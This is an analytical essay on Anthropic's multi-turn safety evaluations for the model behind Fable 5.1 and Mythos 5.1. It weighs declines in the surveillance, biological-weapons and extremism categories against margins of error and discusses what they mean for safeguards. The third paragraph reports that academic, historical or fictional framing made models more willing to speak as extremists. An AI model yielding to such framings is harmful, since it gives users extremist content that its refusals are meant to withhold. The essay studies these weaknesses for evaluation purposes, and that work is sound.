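Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 handled long conversations about as well as Mythos 5 overall, but did worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. In the text, Anthropic gives no figures for these declines and doesn't call them statistically significant. Its multi-turn election test has twelve scenarios with ten conversations each. With a surveillance test of that size and both models scoring about 90%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them would be about 8 points if the conversations were independent, and about 18 points if conversations within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5. A modest decline in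 one of these categories could easily be due to chance.

The surveillance pattern has some support because it recurred three weeks later, when Opus 5.5 also did worse than Opus 5. Comparisons with much older cards are less useful because Anthropic updated its surveillance test for Claude Sonnet 5. The two declines justify running new scenarios. A prediction that the weakness would continue would also have been easy to check on the next model, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9.

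In the extremism transcripts, reviewers found the new model slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise, which suggests that the framing contributes to the problem. Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness to fictional framings in Opus 5. Running the same requests with and without the academic or historical framing would test this directly. Until then, the evidence favors a targeted instruction in the system prompt, which already reduced the problem on the consumer site, over a broad new filter that would also block historians.

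For biological weapons, the decision about safeguards hardly depends on whether the decline is real. There is no consistent downward trend, since Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 in this category. Anthropic kept Fable 5's biological safeguards on Fable 5.1 because it judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A perfect score in the multi-turn test wouldn't have justified removing those safeguards. The decline matters more for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic relaxes some of the safeguards for vetted life-science users, so preventing misuse depends more on the model's own refusals.
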